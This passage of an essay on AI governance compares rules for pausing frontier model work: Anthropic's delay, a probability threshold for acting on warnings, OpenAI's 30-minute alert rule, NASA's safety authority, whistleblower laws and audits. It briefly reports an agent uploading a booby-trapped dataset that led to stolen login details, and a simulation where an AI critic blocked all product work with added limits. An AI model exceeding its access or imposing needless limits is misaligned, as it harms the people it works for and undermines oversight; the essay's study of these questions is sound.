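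Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development once the threshold is met only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the competitors at that level can make a strong case that their own models are safe. Otherwise it says it would "strongly consider" a pause. Even so, on 30 November 2026 it announced a six-week delay to its latest model so that researchers could develop new protections. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

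Anthropic paused nine months after it gave up its promise to pause, which suggests that a company can stop without a binding rule. But Amodei also decides whether the progress is satisfactory, so the delay doesn't protect against a mistake in his judgement.

A company could make its promises harder to rewrite without making them permanent. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version, but it may do so on the day the changes take effect. Delaying any weaker rule by six months, or exempting models already in testing from it, would prevent a manager from seeing a bad result and then weakening the rule. The drawback of the delay is that the company might have to follow a bad rule for another six months.

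### When a doubtful warning is enough

Thresholds work badly when the evidence is ambiguous, which Anthropic found it often is. Under a different kind of rule, a company decides whether a warning is likely enough to justify a pause, rather than whether it is true.

A pause is worthwhile if the probability that the warning is real, multiplied by the harm of ignoring a real one, is greater than the cost of pausing. Dividing by the harm gives the lowest probability that justifies stopping:

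probability of a real problem > cost of a pause ÷ harm of a missed incident

If a missed incident does 50 times as much harm as a pause, the result is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. The table applies this to 100 warnings, counting each pause as one unit of harm and each missed incident as 50. It assumes that a pause prevents the incident's harm completely.

| Share of warnings that are real | Cost of ignoring all 100 | Cost of pausing for all 100 |
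|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 2% | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 250 | 100 |
| 17% | 850 | 100 |

At 5%, 95 of every 100 pauses will be unnecessary, and staff will complain about them. But ignoring the warnings would still do two and a half times as much harm as pausing. The last row uses the 17% from the earlier example of a model that had failed one imperfect test. The manager in that example was right to think the model was probably safe, but under this rule he should have paused.

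The 2% minimum rises to 4% if a pause can prevent only half of the harm because some of it has already happened. The minimum also rises with the length of the pause. If a one-day pause does a fiftieth as much harm as an incident, a ten-day pause does a fifth as much, and someone would need to think a problem at least 20% likely to justify committing to it from the start. Weak evidence can therefore justify a short pause to investigate, but a long one is usually justified only if the investigation finds something.

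This rule works better for reasonable doubt than for the Semmelweis reflex. A manager who honestly puts the risk at 5% will pause even though he thinks the warning is false. A manager who rejects the warning by reflex may put the risk at 0.1%, which is low enough for him to continue under the rule. A company can reduce this problem by fixing the ratio of harm to the cost of pausing before any warning arrives, and by having someone who isn't responsible for meeting a launch date estimate the probability. It can also pause by default, without estimating the probability.

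### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI adopted a rule for the most severe monitoring alerts that doesn't require anyone to prove the danger is real. OpenAI expects a pause unless responders can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Suppose 10% of such alerts are real and the team has half an hour for checks. A quick check might clear 90% of false alarms but also 30% of real problems. An alert it clears still has a 3.6% chance of being real, so under the 2% rule the team should pause. A better check, which clears 95% of false alarms and only 10% of real problems, lowers that chance to 1.2%, and the work can continue. If "conclusively" means more certain than that, OpenAI's rule is stricter than the 2% rule, which seems sensible for a pause that may last only an hour or two.

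The new 30-minute rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June 2026, because responders had traced the alert to real misbehaviour and could not have called it a false positive. However, the rule might not have applied, because OpenAI wrote it for alerts about models' behaviour and the June alert came from an ordinary cybersecurity tool. The company is also drafting rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, and these could cover alerts like this one.

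Thirty minutes may also be too long. OpenAI aims to send the alert itself within 30 minutes, so up to an hour could go by before anyone has to pause. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a booby-trapped dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35, and by 05:04 login details from Hugging Face's systems were on the agents' message board. OpenAI says people who receive an alert can end an experiment at once, and it is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. It has not published how often the alarms go off or how often they are false, so outsiders can't yet tell how much the rule disrupts work or whether staff follow it when a deadline is close.

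### A second route to the top

A rule about pausing doesn't help if the person who could order the pause never hears of the problem. After the Columbia accident, the investigation board told NASA to set up an independent technical authority that would control the safety requirements and decide every request to waive them. It would have its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under such a system, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed Challenger's boosters, could not have waived the launch constraint on them by himself.

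NASA created the authority and later divided it among engineering, safety and medical staff, who have their own reporting line to headquarters and can formally appeal against a decision. In an early test of the authority in June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against the next shuttle launch because foam could still break off from parts of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their case and overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. The shuttle launched on 4 July and the flight was a success.

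Unlike with Challenger, the person who made the decision knew about the objection. An independent authority can get a warning to the person in charge but can't make that person agree. Griffin's decision may have been a good one, but the safe landing doesn't show whether it was.

NASA also asked Nancy Leveson, the engineer who investigated the Therac-25, and her colleagues at MIT to analyse the new authority. They built a computer model of it in 2005 and warned that its own success could weaken it. If the authority catches problems and accidents stop, managers start to think the risk is low and move money and good engineers elsewhere. The warning came from a model rather than from observed events, but it fits the way NASA's confidence had grown before both accidents.

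Anthropic has a weaker version of such a route. Its staff can report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously to a choice of several recipients, including at least one executive outside the responsible officer's line of command. The board receives a summary every quarter. Anthropic also promises those who report protection from retaliation, and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. But the channel covers only breaches of the policy. A tester with an alarming result has no breach to report if the company has followed every procedure, and the channel covers less each time Anthropic removes a promise from the policy.

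Giving more people access to findings can also help prevent wrongful dismissal. Anthropic gives the full text of its risk reports to at least 200 employees, any of whom may notice that the public version leaves out something important. But wider access exposes sensitive material to more people. Until July 2026, Anthropic gave the full text to all staff with regular clearance. They now receive a lightly redacted copy because, Anthropic explained, some of the material had become too sensitive to share so widely.

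### What the law gives an employee

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. So far, the law mostly requires developers to publish and report, and in some places forbids them from punishing staff who speak up.

| Law | In force | What it offers an employee with a finding |
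|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Protection from retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel at large developers |
| EU AI Act, with the EU's whistleblower directive | 2 August 2026 for reports of breaches of the Act | Protection from retaliation for reporting a breach |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Little of its own, but the state's general whistleblower law applies |
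| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | An outside auditor who may find what managers ignored |

California's law is the most specific. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other rules. She can report this to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. If she shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company, which holds most of the records, must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

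But SB 53 covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off could hardly have claimed a risk that large. The law's list of people employees can report to also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR. Even if his account is right, SB 53 might not have protected those conversations, though other laws might have.

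New York's general law is broader in some ways, since it also covers former employees and contractors. The European directive protects contractors too, and in some circumstances people who go public. But its protection depends on a breach of the AI Act, and a tester may have an alarming result without one. The directive also may not help people outside the EU, where most of those who test models for the large American companies work.

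The laws do more about disclosure. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours. Williams and Freund mention that SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. Regulators can punish false or misleading reports, which gives executives a reason to ask their testers what they have found. But incident rules mainly cover past events, and none of these laws requires a company to believe a test result or act on it in any particular way.

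Audits could uncover problems that nobody reports. Illinois will be the first American state to require large developers to commission one every year. The trial with factory auditors in Gujarat suggests that an audit's reliability depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Anthropic's policy addresses part of this problem. Its outside reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. But Anthropic still selects them, and it has to commission a full review only if the models have crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report omits important information. In a separate yearly check, an outside party examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

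### When false alarms cost too much

All of these rules make it easier to pause, and a company that pauses too easily will eventually ignore its own rules. The company can use the same formula to decide when not to pause. Suppose a monitoring system raises 1,000 alerts, of which only five are real. Using the same figures as before, ignoring every alert leads to a loss of 250 units, while pausing for every alert leads to a loss of 1,000, so refusing to pause for every alert from this system is not wrongful dismissal.

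It is better to check each alert before pausing. If a check costs a twentieth as much as a pause, clears 95% of false alarms and misses 10% of real problems, checking all 1,000 alerts costs 50 units. About 54 alerts remain, so the pauses cost another 54, and the missed problems cost about 25 on average. The total is roughly 129, about half the cost of ignoring every alert. OpenAI's half-hour for investigation could have this effect if the checks are good enough. If they aren't, responders will probably learn to dismiss alerts as noise.

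A simulation in *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, September 2026) produced an extreme case of too much caution. Language models played the staff of an invented technology company through nine periods between 1990 and 2040. Departments proposed strategies, a critic called the Red Team attacked them, and a board decided. In one of the four runs, the critic kept its own memory between periods and attached a numerical limit to every proposal, for instance that the company should stop if fewer than three of ten managers confirmed a problem. The board accepted every limit, and the company spent fifty simulated years on small trials without ever building a product.

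This company also had the highest average score across the six historical periods, 66 out of 100, compared with 60 to 65 for the others. The scoring rewarded discipline and did not penalize a company for building nothing. An AI company could make the same mistake if it judged a safety team only by the dangers the team missed, without counting the good models it delayed.

The simulation is very weak evidence about real companies. The firm froze in one of four runs, and the runs differed in other ways, so Ghosh can't show that the numerical limits caused the paralysis. The same model played the staff and judged their decisions, and in the later runs it had probably seen records of the first. The decisions were about business strategy, not safety, and no shareholders or customers could object to fifty years without a product. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within months of their pauses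 in the summer of 2026. Ghosh's advice to weigh the harm of inaction when designing a critic is good, but simple arithmetic supports it better than the simulation does.
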